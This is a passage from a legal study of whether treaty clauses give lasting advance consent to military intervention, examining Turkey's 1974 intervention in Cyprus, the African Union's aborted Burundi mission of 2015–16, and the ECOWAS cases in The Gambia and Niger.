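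Makarios told the Security Council that the coup was an invasion by Greece and that Turkish Cypriots would suffer from it too. He asked members to use every means at their disposal to restore constitutional order and get the Greek officers out. Coming from the president of Cyprus, this account was strong evidence of a breach of the Treaty of Guarantee. But he appealed to the Council and did not ask Turkey or Britain to send troops, so his speech was not an invitation to intervene.

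On 20 July, Rossides objected that the landing violated the treaty and the UN Charter, since "action" meant peaceful measures. Even if the treaty did allow force, he argued, a guarantor power could use it only to protect the constitution. In this report's terms, he was mainly denying that the clause applied, but by saying the troops had no right to be there, he also made clear that Cyprus did not want them. The coup regime resisted too, and at 6.37 that morning state radio called on Greek Cypriots to take up arms. But the Council had refused to recognise the regime, so it could not revoke consent on Cyprus's behalf.

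Turkish Cypriot leaders supported the landing. Denktaş, who had become vice-president, later wrote that Turkey could not stand by while Turkish Cypriots were being killed. The constitution allowed him to veto some decisions on foreign affairs, but this did not give him the power to invite an army. By 14 August it was even clearer that Cyprus did not consent, because Clerides, who held office lawfully and had been negotiating with Turkey in person, opposed the second offensive.

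### Whether Turkey met the conditions

Even if "action" included force, Turkey had to meet Article IV's other conditions. It had little difficulty showing a breach. Ecevit called the coup a flagrant violation of Cyprus's independence and described the landing as "an act to put an end to invasion". Most members of the Security Council shared his view of the coup. France said that Greece bore a special responsibility for it, and the United States said that Greece bore a heavy share of the blame for provoking the Turkish action.

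Article IV's consultation requirement is harder for Turkey to satisfy. Ecevit consulted Britain but not Greece, and Callaghan complained in Geneva that Turkey had acted before anyone could bring Greece in as a guarantor power. Kareklas adds that the messages the American diplomat Joseph Sisco carried between Athens and Ankara did not meet the requirement. Turkey can reply that the drafters could not have meant to let a guarantor power overthrow the Cypriot government and then delay the response by asking for talks.

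An offer of talks weakens that reply. The British delegate told the UN Security Council's *Seventeen Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting* (1974) that Britain had invited the Greek and Turkish governments to London for 21 July. Greece had accepted the idea of talks on the night of the 19th, and Turkey had not answered. The Greek government may have been stalling while Sampson consolidated power. But five days after the coup, it was too early to conclude that joint action was impossible, because the Council was still negotiating a resolution and Britain had offered a meeting of all three guarantor powers.

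Turkey's aim was also doubtful from the beginning. Ecevit would not tell journalists whether he intended to restore Makarios or whether the troops would leave once they controlled the island. A Turkish communiqué gave protecting Turkish Cypriots' lives and property as a purpose. The violence of 1963 and 1964 made that a serious concern, but Article IV permits action only to restore the 1960 order, so protecting civilians qualifies only as part of that aim.

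Turkey had a fair point that simply returning Makarios to office would have restored only the position of 14 July 1974, which already differed from the 1960 settlement. The power-sharing constitution had not functioned since the crisis of 1963. The Turkish Cypriots had left or lost their posts in the government, and each community blamed the other. Turkey could reasonably have insisted on restoring the vice-president's powers too, but the treaty gave it no right to replace the constitution with something it preferred.

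Kareklas suggests that Turkey should also have followed a procedure for settling disputes, first by negotiation and then by a tribunal. This argument is weak because the procedure was in the Treaty of Establishment and applied to disputes about "the present Treaty". That treaty mainly concerned the new state and the British bases. Neither the Treaty of Guarantee nor any obvious principle extends the procedure to Article IV of the Guarantee.

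### Whether the occupation served the permitted aim

The second offensive is much harder to justify under the treaty than the July one. By then Sampson was out of office, his lawful successor was in place, and the government that organised the coup had fallen. According to Kareklas, Turkey had also received assurances in Geneva about constitutional government and the safety of Turkish Cypriots. Turkey might have answered that, after 1963, it had little reason to trust assurances from a Greek Cypriot leader. But the offensive divided the island, and in Article II Turkey and the other guarantor powers had undertaken to prohibit, so far as concerned them, activity that promoted partition.

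The occupation then became the basis for separate institutions. Turkish Cypriot leaders proclaimed a federated state in February 1975 and an independent Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus in 1983. If the troops had been serving to restore the 1960 constitution, they would have been working against this separation.

Many observers judged Turkey's July landing and its August offensive differently. Kareklas reports that on 29 July 1974 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe treated the first landing as the exercise of a treaty right. This was the clearest endorsement Turkey received, although the Assembly's members were national parliamentarians and did not bind their governments. Support for that view ended after the August offensive. In 1987 a House of Commons committee called the extension of the occupation from August 1974 onwards illegal under the 1960 treaties, the Charter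 and general international law. Academic opinion is less favourable to Turkey, even about the July landing. The German lawyer Frank Hoffmeister found that almost all authors consider the invasion unlawful.

The August offensive exceeded any permission that the treaty gave, so it is as poor evidence about advance consent as the American invasion of Panama. The reactions in July are more useful.

### What the UN resolutions prove

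The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 353 (1974) on the day of the landing. It called on all states to respect Cyprus's sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity, and on everyone fighting to cease fire. It demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention that was "in contravention of" this call. In paragraph 4, it asked for the withdrawal of foreign soldiers who were in Cyprus "otherwise than under the authority of international agreements", including the officers whom Makarios had asked Greece on 2 July to recall.

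Kareklas quotes the demand for an end to intervention and concludes that the invasion was illegal, but he does not mention that paragraph 4 exempts troops present under an international agreement. Turkey could argue that troops who had landed under Article IV met this condition and did not have to leave. The demand does not clearly rule out that argument, because it covers only intervention that violates Cyprus's sovereignty, and a defender of treaty consent would say that an authorised operation does not violate it.

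The exemption was needed because Greek and Turkish contingents had been stationed on the island under the Treaty of Alliance since 1960, and the Council wanted to remove the Greek officers in the National Guard without ordering those contingents out. The Soviet delegate explained that the specific reference to personnel meant the Greek officers. Indonesia's delegate asked for the departure of troops who were not there under existing agreements. Neither suggested that the exemption covered the Turkish soldiers who had landed that morning.

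The speeches are better evidence of what governments thought. Twelve Council members explained their votes before the Byelorussian delegate spoke, and none endorsed Turkey's reading of Article IV. Costa Rica called the landing an unjustified violation of another state's territorial integrity, whatever the reasons for it. The American delegate was not convinced that foreign military intervention in Cyprus had "at any time been justifiable". France came closest to addressing the legal question, saying that Turkey had invoked the treaty and used force to protect interests "which should have been preserved by peaceful means". But no delegate said that Article IV excluded force, or that a treaty could never authorise force against a state's wishes.

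The exemption therefore shows the Council recognised that treaties could give some foreign troops a right to be in Cyprus. It does not show whether the Council accepted or rejected a Turkish right to invade. Its treatment of the Greek officers is clearer. Cyprus had invited them, Makarios had withdrawn the invitation, and the Council supported him without asking whether he had given enough notice. This fits the uncontroversial rule that a state can end ad hoc consent quickly. The Council listed the officers among personnel who were not there under international agreements, so it left open whether treaty consent is harder to end.

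On 16 August, after the second offensive, the Council recorded its formal disapproval of the "unilateral military actions undertaken against the Republic of Cyprus". This was stronger than anything in resolution 353. The plural "actions" may include the July landing, but the Council did not use this language until August. Members may have objected mainly to Turkey going beyond anything the treaty could have permitted. They may also have been reluctant to criticise Turkey in July because doing so could have helped Sampson and the Greek military government, both out of power by August.

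General Assembly resolution 3212, of 1 November 1974, urged the speedy withdrawal of "all foreign armed forces" from Cyprus and an end to all foreign interference there, with no exemption for troops present under international agreements. The Assembly also considered the constitutional system a matter for the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot communities, which counts against a standing right for three outside powers to restore it. All 117 states that voted, including Turkey, supported the resolution, and the Security Council endorsed it in December. Turkey's vote is hard to reconcile with a right to stay indefinitely, but it is compatible with a belief that the original landing was lawful, because the Assembly did not say whether Turkey had broken the law in July and set no date for withdrawal.

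The Security Council passed resolution 367 in March 1975, a month after the proclamation of the federated state. It regretted that unilateral decision and asked all states to refrain from any attempt to partition the island or unite it with another country, both of which the Treaty of Guarantee prohibits. The Council thus upheld the purpose of the 1960 settlement against the side that claimed to be enforcing it, but again did not rule on the right to intervene. In 1983 it declared the northern republic's proclamation of independence incompatible with the Treaty of Guarantee. It is therefore hard to argue that the Council regarded the whole treaty as void, though it may have taken a different view of Article IV.

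### The Adana agreement in 2019

Turkey relied on treaty consent again when it sent troops into north-eastern Syria in October 2019. In the Adana agreement of 1998, Syria had promised to stop the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, from operating on its territory. According to published versions of an annex, Turkey could take security measures up to five kilometres inside Syria if Syria failed to do so. In a letter to the Security Council, Turkey cited the agreement as a contractual basis for fighting terrorism that came from Syrian territory, alongside self-defence and the Council's resolutions on terrorism.

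Syria called the operation aggression, but earlier that year it had said that it still adhered to the Adana agreement and had accused Turkey of breaking it by supporting armed groups. Syria therefore accepted the treaty but denied that it justified Turkey's actions, much as Cyprus did before the European Commission of Human Rights. Turkey's operation also went far deeper than five kilometres. Other governments could reject it on that ground alone, and Turkey had separately claimed self-defence, so their criticism is even weaker evidence about advance consent than the debates of July 1974.

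### The guarantees in the settlement talks

The Treaty of Guarantee remains one of the main obstacles to a settlement in Cyprus. Talks at Crans-Montana in Switzerland collapsed in July 2017 without agreement on the guarantees or the Turkish troops. Greece and the Greek Cypriots wanted to abolish the right of unilateral intervention, which many Turkish Cypriots regard as their protection against a repeat of the violence of 1963. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had proposed replacing that right with new security and monitoring arrangements.

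At informal UN meetings in March and July 2025, participants agreed on smaller matters, such as youth affairs and the environment. In October 2025 Turkish Cypriots elected Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation, as their leader, which improved the prospects for formal talks. Those talks had not resumed by the start of 2026. The treaty was still in force, and there was no agreement on how to interpret Article IV.

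Kareklas would prefer to leave Greece and Turkey out of any future guarantee. If they must have a role, he proposes a regional arrangement modelled on the 1960 treaty but expressly excluding unilateral military intervention. That would end the argument about what "action" means. The Turkish Cypriots would still need another assurance that a Greek Cypriot majority could not dismantle the new constitution, and they are unlikely to accept one that the majority can cancel.

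## The African Union and Burundi: what happened when the state refused

The African Union's intervention clause avoids two of the problems that make Cyprus poor evidence about advance consent. Lawyers agree that it covers military action, and no state can decide alone to use it. In December 2015 the Union threatened to use the clause against Burundi, where political violence had killed hundreds of people. Burundi refused to admit any troops, and six weeks later the Union dropped the plan.

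### Who can decide to intervene

African leaders adopted the African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, in July 2000. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances", namely war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder and torture when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

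Only the Assembly, made up of all the heads of state and government, can decide to intervene. It acts by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. Hathaway and colleagues describe this as two thirds of the members present, but Article 7 of the Act refers to two thirds of the member states. In January 2016 the Union had 54 members, so an intervention needed 36 votes, and an absence had the same effect as a vote against. Under Article 26, the Assembly also settles disputes about the Act's meaning, by the same majority, until the Union has a court for this. A government that denies committing any of the three crimes must therefore argue its case before the leaders who are deciding whether to send troops.

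The Peace and Security Council, a body of fifteen elected member states, can recommend intervention to the Assembly and authorise peacekeeping missions itself. But Dersso (2016), an Ethiopian legal scholar who wrote an inside account of the Burundi decision, explains that the Council cannot deploy a peacekeeping mission on its own authority if the host government refuses.

### What Article 4(j) adds

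Article 4(j) gives member states the right to request intervention from the Union "in order to restore peace and security". The president of the Comoros made such a request when Mohammed Bacar held on to power on the island of Anjouan after an illegal election. In March 2008 troops led by Tanzania and Sudan removed Bacar. In *Intervention pursuant to article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act*, Amvane (2015) notes that the Assembly did not ask the UN Security Council to authorise the operation, and sees no conflict with the UN Charter because the Comorian government had requested it.

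Comparing the two provisions suggests that Article 4(h) does not require a request. If it did, it would add almost nothing, because a government that wanted help against mass killing could already ask for it under Article 4(j), without proving that anyone had committed a crime. Article 4(g) supports this reading, since it prohibits interference by "any Member State" but does not mention the Union.

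Article 4(j) does not specify that the requesting state must be the one receiving the troops. The Belgian research institute GRIP (2016) reads "Member States" as the two-thirds majority in the Assembly, which would remove the contrast between the two provisions because both could then operate without the territorial state's agreement. Amvane's reading is more convincing, because GRIP's would let the members avoid the limits in Article 4(h) by calling their decision a request.

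Even so, the comparison is mainly evidence against the fresh-request rule. A clause may authorize intervention without a request and still lose that effect when the government objects, as supporters of the revocation rule believe. Whether African states meant Article 4(h) to override an objection depends more on why they wrote it.

### A clause written after Rwanda

The African Union replaced the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), which African states had founded in 1963 to defend their independence and end colonial rule. The OAU's charter prohibited interference in members' internal affairs. Ben Kioko, the African Union's legal adviser, described the move away from this rule in *The right of intervention under the African Union's Constitutive Act* (2003). According to Amvane, who draws on Kioko's article, the rule kept the OAU from acting against Idi Amin in Uganda and Jean-Bédel Bokassa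 in the Central African Republic in the 1970s. The OAU also failed to prevent or stop the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Kioko called its assembly a kind of club in which heads of state avoided criticising one another.

These examples are good evidence that the drafters wanted a power to act against an unwilling government. Amin would certainly have objected to troops sent to stop his killings. If an objection ended the consent given by treaty, Article 4(h) would have been useless in the cases that led states to write it.

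The drafters seem to have given less thought to how the clause would fit with the rest of international law. Kioko reports that when someone asked whether the Union could intervene other than through the UN Security Council, others, frustrated with the UN's record in Africa, dismissed the question "out of hand". Amvane also cites the lawyer Tiyanjana Maluwa, who found that the drafting debates did not address the UN Charter's rule on regional enforcement action. Neither account mentions any discussion of whether a member could withdraw its permission while remaining in the Union.

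### The 2003 amendment and the exit rule

Under Article 31 of the original Act, a member may leave the Union by giving a year's written notice, and it must meet its obligations during that year. If Burundi had given notice on 18 December 2015, the day after the Union's threat, Article 4(h) would have continued to bind it until December 2016. So if treaty consent lasts until a state lawfully leaves, Burundi could not have ended its consent before the Assembly met in January.

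African leaders adopted amendments in 2003 that would repeal Article 31, leaving the Act without an exit provision. Under the Vienna Convention, a state would then be presumed to have no right to withdraw. The amendments would also add a fourth ground for intervention, "a serious threat to legitimate order", on the Peace and Security Council's recommendation. In the title of a 2003 article, Kathryn Sturman and Evarist Baimu called this a shift "from human security to regime security". A government could try to present an uprising as such a threat, whereas the original clause covers crimes that governments often commit themselves.

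The amendments take effect only after two thirds of the members have ratified them. Too few had done so at the time of the Burundi crisis, so the Union could invoke only the three original grounds against Burundi. Some published versions of the Act nevertheless include the new wording as if it were already law.

### Whether joining the Union is consent in advance

Amvane argues that it is, because the Charter's ban on force does not apply when the state concerned consents, and the members consented to Article 4(h) when they ratified the Act. But earlier in the same article he distinguishes the Comoros operation from one under Article 4(h) on the ground that the Comorian government had consented. If ratification is consent, an operation under Article 4(h) has consent too. He also thinks that the Union must normally ask the UN Security Council for authorisation, and may act alone only if the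 Council fails to decide. He therefore defends advance consent less firmly than Hathaway and colleagues do.

The International Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, takes the opposite position in *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* (2016), stating that without Burundi's consent the Union needed the Security Council's approval. Burundi had long been a member of the Union, so this makes sense only if joining did not count as the required consent. Crisis Group does not argue the point, but Olivier Corten's position that a real use of force requires ad hoc consent would support it. GRIP takes a position between the two. It thinks the Union's own rules allowed the Assembly to send troops without Burundi's agreement, but that the Union would also have needed the UN's approval.

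Amvane and Crisis Group disagree about whether a state's membership in the Union can replace its government's consent at the time of an intervention. Amvane better explains why states wrote Article 4(h), but Crisis Group's position is more consistent with the Union's conduct in 2015, when its officials repeatedly sought consent that, on Amvane's argument, they already had.

### The ultimatum of 17 December 2015

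In 2000, during a civil war fought largely between Hutu and Tutsi groups, Burundian parties signed a peace agreement that limited presidents to two terms. The African Union was one of the agreement's guarantors. In April 2015 the ruling party announced that President Pierre Nkurunziza would stand for a third term, and protests began. The Constitutional Court accepted his candidacy, an attempted coup failed in May, and he won an election in July.

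On 11 December armed men attacked three military posts in the capital, Bujumbura. Wilén and Williams report in *The African Union and coercive diplomacy* (2018) that government forces pursued the attackers into nearby districts and killed many young men there without trial. At least 87 people died, more than in any earlier incident of the crisis.

Six days later the ambassadors on the Peace and Security Council authorised a mission known by its French acronym, MAPROBU. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2015) provided for up to 5,000 soldiers and police for an initial six months, with tasks that included helping to protect civilians under imminent threat. Burundi chaired the Council that month, but its delegation had to leave the room while the others deliberated. The ambassadors gave the Burundian government 96 hours to accept the mission. If it refused, they would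 recommend that the Assembly intervene under Article 4(h).

The ambassadors based the mission's authorisation on the Council's founding protocol, including its provisions on early response and preventive deployment, and mentioned Article 4(h) only as the next step after a refusal. They warned of a "real risk" of widespread violence and condemned the killings, but did not find that anyone had committed one of the three crimes. Many accounts nevertheless treat Article 4(h) as the mission's legal basis. Dersso writes that the Union expressly relied on it. The EastAfrican's *AU proposes 5,000 peacekeepers for Burundi* (2015) cited a diplomat who had attended the meeting and thought the Council had invoked a rule that made consent unnecessary.

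The 96-hour deadline rested on a different promise, Article 7(3) of the protocol, in which members agree to accept and implement the Council's decisions. The ambassadors cited it when they urged Burundi to admit the mission. They treated consent as something Burundi had a duty to give, much as Germany had a duty to let the *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. Under Article 23 of the Constitutive Act, the Assembly can punish a member that ignores the Union's decisions, for instance by cutting its transport links. But a breach of Article 7(3) would not by itself have allowed troops to enter. The Union would still have needed Article 4(h), another legal ground such as UN authorisation, or for Burundi to change its mind.

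The ambassadors also asked the UN Security Council for a supporting resolution under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with coercive measures. Crisis Group reports that the Security Council merely took note of the decision "with interest".

### How Burundi refused

Burundi's parliament rejected the mission unanimously on 21 December, the day the deadline expired. VOA's *Burundi Rejects AU Force Deployment* reports that the country's National Security Council, which included Nkurunziza and the entire cabinet, did the same a day later. The foreign minister then wrote to the Union, describing MAPROBU as an invasion force. On 30 December Nkurunziza announced that Burundians would fight any troops that came. The recognised government and parliament had both objected, so unlike in Cyprus after the coup, there was no doubt about who spoke for the state.

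The government gave its reasons in a memorandum for the January summit, and its ambassador to the UN later circulated it (Shingiro (2016), in *Letter dated 4 February 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Burundi*). The government argued that no force could deploy without the consent of member states, of which Burundi was one. It also denied that there had been genocide or crimes against humanity, and complained that the Peace and Security Council had relied on false reports. In December, a presidential spokesman had said that the UN Security Council would first have to endorse the Union's decision, according to Citi FM, a Ghanaian radio station.

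Burundi objected to the mission and denied the facts that could have justified intervention. It did not announce that it was leaving the Union or revoking the permission in Article 4(h), and its memorandum never mentions that article. In the memorandum, Burundi even accused Rwanda of violating the Constitutive Act by sheltering Burundian rebels, citing a rule that appears only in the 2003 amendments. A lawyer who accepts the revocation rule could still treat the refusal as a revocation, because the judges in the Congo case did not require any particular words. If the treaty instead binds a state until it lawfully leaves, the refusal did not affect that permission, and the only remaining question under the Act was whether Burundi's situation met the conditions in Article 4(h).

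### The retreat in January 2016

The Union began to soften its position before the deadline passed. On 19 December Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, who chaired its secretariat, the African Union Commission, wrote to UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon that planning for the mission was "premised on the assumption" that Burundi would consent. Ban (2015) forwarded her letter to the Security Council in *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General*. The military plan that the Commission presented on 21 January was based on the same assumption. By then officials were also considering a smaller force with a mandate adjusted to Burundi's concerns.

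The Peace and Security Council met again on 29 January at the level of heads of state, though some members sent ministers. Dersso describes a closed session in which most members were silent. President Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia argued that there was no point in discussing a deployment without consent from Burundi's elected government, and promised to fight the use of force "tooth and nail". Tanzania's foreign minister, Augustine Mahiga, thought that troops would wreck the peace talks and cause people to flee, and pointed out that violence had fallen since December. President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, who chaired the meeting, agreed that sending troops was premature but added that the Union could return to the idea if talks failed.

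The Commission's draft decision still recommended that the Assembly approve the use of Article 4(h). Chad and South Africa were among the members that asked for references to military intervention to be removed. In its *Communique* (2016), the African Union Peace and Security Council noted Burundi's refusal and decided not to deploy MAPROBU because it was "premature to send such a force". The Council did not say that it lacked the legal power to do so.

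The Assembly met over the next two days, and Burundi's delegation attended. Idriss Déby, Chad's president and the Assembly's new chair, told the delegates that their country was sovereign and that the Union could not force it to accept the mission, but he insisted that they could not pretend all was well. The leaders never voted on intervention. In the African Union's *Decision on the Activities of the Peace and Security Council*, they agreed to send a delegation of heads of state to Burundi and mentioned neither MAPROBU nor Article 4(h).

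Burundi immediately gave the outcome a legal meaning that the leaders had not. In a communiqué of 1 February, the government welcomed what it called a decision not to send troops without the Burundian people's "request or consent". The Assembly had made no such decision. If it had, the decision would have been a useful precedent for the view that a present objection always prevails.

### Why the Union gave way

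During the summit, the Union's envoy, Ibrahima Fall, said that the Union had never meant to intervene without consent, and called the idea "unimaginable". This is hard to believe, because the ambassadors had promised to recommend such an intervention if Burundi refused. Dlamini-Zuma's letter is better evidence that senior officials thought they needed consent, because she wrote it before the refusal. But she was also asking the UN to help pay for the mission, which gave her a practical reason to present it as one that Burundi would accept.

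Among the leaders, Jammeh clearly regarded consent as essential, and Déby may have done so too. Obiang's position is hard to reconcile with that belief, because he left open the possibility of sending troops later. A leader who thought force without consent was always illegal would also have had little reason to settle for the word "premature". Some leaders may have believed instead that the Union needed either Burundi's consent or the UN Security Council's approval. That would explain why the ambassadors had asked for a Chapter VII resolution, but it differs from the view that an objection is always decisive.

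Lack of votes is a stronger explanation. No member state argued seriously for MAPROBU at the January meetings. Crisis Group found that the Commission had written the December communiqué and that most ambassadors had not cleared it with their governments. One official estimated that only about a third had sent it to their capitals during the 24 hours allowed for objections. Burundi's envoys then travelled around the continent arguing that the crisis was under control. Wilén and Williams conclude that this diplomacy worked partly because several authoritarian leaders did not want a precedent that others might later use against them.

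African ministers re-elected Burundi to the Peace and Security Council with 38 votes the day before the Council met. Dersso cautiously treats this as a sign that many governments did not consider the situation grave enough for intervention. It is weak evidence, because Burundi and Chad stood unopposed for Central Africa's two-year seats. Still, any nineteen African Union members could have blocked an intervention by withholding their votes, and the Commission had done little to win the 36 votes needed.

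The Union would also have struggled to find the troops. It expected to use the Eastern Africa Standby Force, a pool of units that states in the region had pledged for emergencies. Burundi's own units were unavailable, and Rwanda's were politically impossible because Burundi accused Rwanda of arming rebels. Uganda and Kenya together already had more than 10,000 soldiers in Somalia. A Western diplomat told Crisis Group that preparing the systems for a Burundi mission would take at least six months. Burundi also had leverage because it supplied about 5,000 soldiers to the Union's mission in Somalia.

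The shortage of troops made the threat less credible, but it does not fully explain why the leaders withdrew it. They could have authorised an intervention to keep up the pressure and left the Commission to look for soldiers. According to Crisis Group, the Commission had conceived MAPROBU mainly as a threat and had not intended to deploy it immediately. Nkurunziza then defied the threat, and most leaders did not want to carry out what their ambassadors had threatened without consulting them. Legal doubts probably made it easier to back down, but there is little sign that they were decisive.

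Many leaders may also have doubted that Article 4(h) applied. It refers to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, but not expressly to a risk of them. Dersso thinks a credible fear of imminent crimes is enough, which fits the aim of preventing another Rwanda. But violence had declined by January, and an unnamed ambassador complained that the information behind the December decision had "exaggerated the threat". In the Assembly, Obiang doubted the need for troops unless there was clear evidence of genocide or civil war. A leader who thought Article 4(h) did not apply could vote against intervention without deciding whether Burundi's objection mattered.

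### What non-use proves

The Union had never used Article 4(h) for a military intervention when Wilén and Williams wrote in 2018, and no later case is known as of December 2026. The Assembly invoked it in 2006 to support the trial of Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, for political killings and torture. It declined to use the article in Darfur and Libya, although the Union recognised that crimes covered by the article had occurred in both.

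A right does not disappear because its holders seldom use it. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice can affect how lawyers interpret a treaty only if it shows that the parties agree on the treaty's meaning. In Burundi's case, some leaders talked about sovereignty, others talked about timing, and most said nothing. Similarly, in customary law, the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that states' failure to act shows a legal duty not to act only if they held back because they believed they had that duty.

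The members' other conduct suggests that they have not quietly abandoned the article. In 2003 they voted to widen it, and in 2015 the Peace and Security Council threatened in writing to use it. But the Union has never claimed that a government's refusal had no legal effect. *In hindsight*, a commentary on the January decision, concludes that African heads of state are "not ready to intervene in a member state without its consent". That fairly describes what they are willing to do, and their reluctance makes Article 4(h) a weak deterrent for any government with enough allies in the Assembly. It does not show whether 36 of them could lawfully have sent the force.

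## West Africa: whether coup leaders can cancel consent given against coups

The government that refused the African Union's troops in 2015 clearly had authority to speak for Burundi. After a coup, it is often unclear who has that authority. The West African bloc ECOWAS has an intervention clause covering the overthrow of an elected government, so the people objecting to foreign troops may be the officers who have just seized power. If their objection cancels the state's consent, the clause gives little protection against a successful coup. If it does not, ECOWAS may invade a country over the objections of the only people governing it.

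ECOWAS sent troops into The Gambia in 2017 and Benin in 2025, both times with the backing of a president whom other states recognised. In Niger in 2023, it threatened to invade without a clear request from anyone. Niger is therefore the better test of whether consent given by treaty survives a coup, even though no invasion followed.

### What the members agreed to in 1999

West African leaders adopted ECOWAS's *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution, Peace-Keeping* in Lomé, Togo, in December 1999. Less than two years earlier, Nigerian troops had reversed a coup in Sierra Leone without advance treaty consent to do so. Soldiers had overthrown President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah in May 1997. He fled to Guinea, asked ECOWAS for help and returned to power by March 1998. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*,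 note that an existing treaty allowed the troops to be in Sierra Leone but did not authorise them to reverse a coup. Nigeria also claimed self-defence, and Olivier Corten thinks it relied on self-defence alone.

Article 25 of the protocol lists six situations in which ECOWAS may act:

- aggression or conflict in a member state, or the threat of it
- conflict between member states
- internal conflict that threatens to cause a humanitarian disaster or seriously threatens peace in the region
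- serious and massive violations of human rights and the rule of law
- the overthrow or attempted overthrow of a democratically elected government
- any other situation that the bloc's Mediation and Security Council decides on.

Article 25(e), the provision on coups, is fairly precise. A state that signs it knows what kind of event would permit intervention, though it may later dispute whether the overthrown government was democratically elected. The final item in Article 25 is much harder to defend as advance consent, because a state cannot know what it is permitting. It comes close to the general permission that Giorgio Gaja thought would conflict with a peremptory norm.

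The Mediation and Security Council has nine member states and can authorise force with as few as four votes. The heads of state elect seven of the members for two years, and the bloc's current and previous chairs hold the other two seats. The state in crisis need not be a member.

Under Article 26, a member state's request is only one of five ways to start the procedure. The Council and the bloc's executive secretary can also start it on their own initiative. This suggests that the drafters did not intend every intervention to depend on a fresh request. Hartmann and Striebinger (2015), in *Writing the Script?*, go further and read the protocol as letting a majority intervene against the target country's will. That is a natural reading, but no article covers an objection by that country.

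In Article 35, members also promise to cooperate fully, especially by letting ECOWAS troops move freely within their territories. This promise is weak evidence that ECOWAS needs further permission. An opponent of the clause could argue that members who had already given complete consent would not need to make it, but it also covers troops crossing one member state to reach another.

Article 52 requires ECOWAS to inform the United Nations of any military intervention. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that ECOWAS does not need the Security Council's approval. The inference is doubtful, because ECOWAS must inform the UN "in accordance with Chapters VII and VIII" of the Charter, and Chapter VIII requires the Council to authorize regional enforcement action. A protocol between fifteen states could not release them from that requirement anyway. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore have to rely on their other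 argument, that an operation with treaty consent is not enforcement action.

### The Gambia in 2017

Yahya Jammeh, who had argued fiercely against sending troops to Burundi, lost The Gambia's presidential election to Adama Barrow on 1 December 2016. He first accepted the result and then rejected it. On 17 December the ECOWAS heads of state resolved to take "all necessary measures to strictly enforce the results".

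Barrow took the oath of office in Dakar, Senegal, on 19 January 2017 and appealed to ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations to help install the elected government. Within hours, 7,000 ECOWAS troops, most of them Senegalese, entered The Gambia, according to Niyo's *More Stick and Less Carrot* (2025). They clashed briefly with soldiers loyal to Jammeh, then paused to give him a last chance to step down. He gave up power and left the country within days.

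The Security Council adopted resolution 2337 on the day the troops went in. It recognised Barrow as president-elect and supported ECOWAS's commitment to securing respect for the voters' will "by political means first". The word "first" may imply that other means could follow, but the resolution did not authorise force. Konchak, in *An Option for ECOWAS?*, reports that several Council members supported the text on the understanding that it did not authorise force, and that the Council did not criticise the operation afterwards.

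Senegal told the Council that the operation rested on Barrow's appeal, and ECOWAS did not expressly cite its treaty. If Barrow was president by then, he had given ad hoc consent, and Jammeh's refusal was not an objection by the state. If Jammeh was still president because he controlled the capital and the army, ECOWAS needed the consent given in the protocol. But a president who refuses to leave office has not obviously overthrown a government, so Article 25(e) fits the case poorly. Konchak suggests that the provision on massive violations of the rule of law might have covered it.

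Erika de Wet and Niyo both read The Gambia and Burundi as evidence that African states treat their intervention clauses as requiring fresh consent. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that it is unclear whether governments mentioned consent for legal or political reasons. They are right about The Gambia, because any government that had Barrow's appeal would have cited it, whatever it thought of the protocol.

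ECOWAS's threat in December 2016 is slightly better evidence for advance consent. According to the International Court of Justice, a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. Barrow had not yet taken office, so the protocol was the most obvious legal basis for a threat. But ECOWAS's leaders did not name a legal basis, and they may have meant to act only after Barrow's inauguration.

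### The coup in Niger and the threat to reverse it

On 26 July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the head of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Tchiani's soldiers confined Bazoum and his family to their home, and two days later Tchiani proclaimed himself president. In a press statement that same day, the UN Security Council called Bazoum's administration the legitimate government.

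On 30 July ECOWAS imposed sanctions and gave the junta, the officers who had taken power, one week to reinstate Bazoum. It said it would otherwise take all measures necessary to restore constitutional order, possibly including force. Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military governments and suspended from ECOWAS, replied that they would treat an intervention in Niger as a declaration of war against them. On 3 August Bazoum published an article in the *Washington Post* asking the United States and "the entire international community to help us restore our constitutional order".

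The deadline passed on 6 August. Four days later ECOWAS ordered a standby force to deploy, though it still described force as a last resort. The junta named a government, called the threats aggression and said it would prosecute Bazoum for treason. On 18 August ECOWAS commissioner Abdel-Fatau Musah said that the troops were "ready to go any time the order is given" and that the military chiefs had chosen a date, according to Africanews' *ECOWAS intervention in Niger* (2023). ECOWAS never gave the order to intervene.

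ECOWAS relied on advance consent more openly than the African Union had in Burundi. Konchak quotes ECOWAS's claims that it was activating a treaty clause on "the application of legitimate force", and that Community law accepted by every member, including Niger, supported the operation. Niger's suspension from the bloc did not weaken this claim because, as Just Security points out, a suspended member remains bound by treaty obligations it has already accepted.

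Konchak also finds signs that other states accepted the claim. France supported ECOWAS's efforts to defeat the coup, and the chair of the African Union's Commission expressed strong support for its decisions. But the African Union's Peace and Security Council welcomed only the search for a peaceful solution, and the United States backed a return to democracy without endorsing force. The UN Security Council expressed its support before ECOWAS issued the ultimatum. These statements show that governments wanted the coup to fail, but not that they accepted that the protocol allowed an invasion. A government could make any of them while believing that ECOWAS still needed a request from Bazoum.

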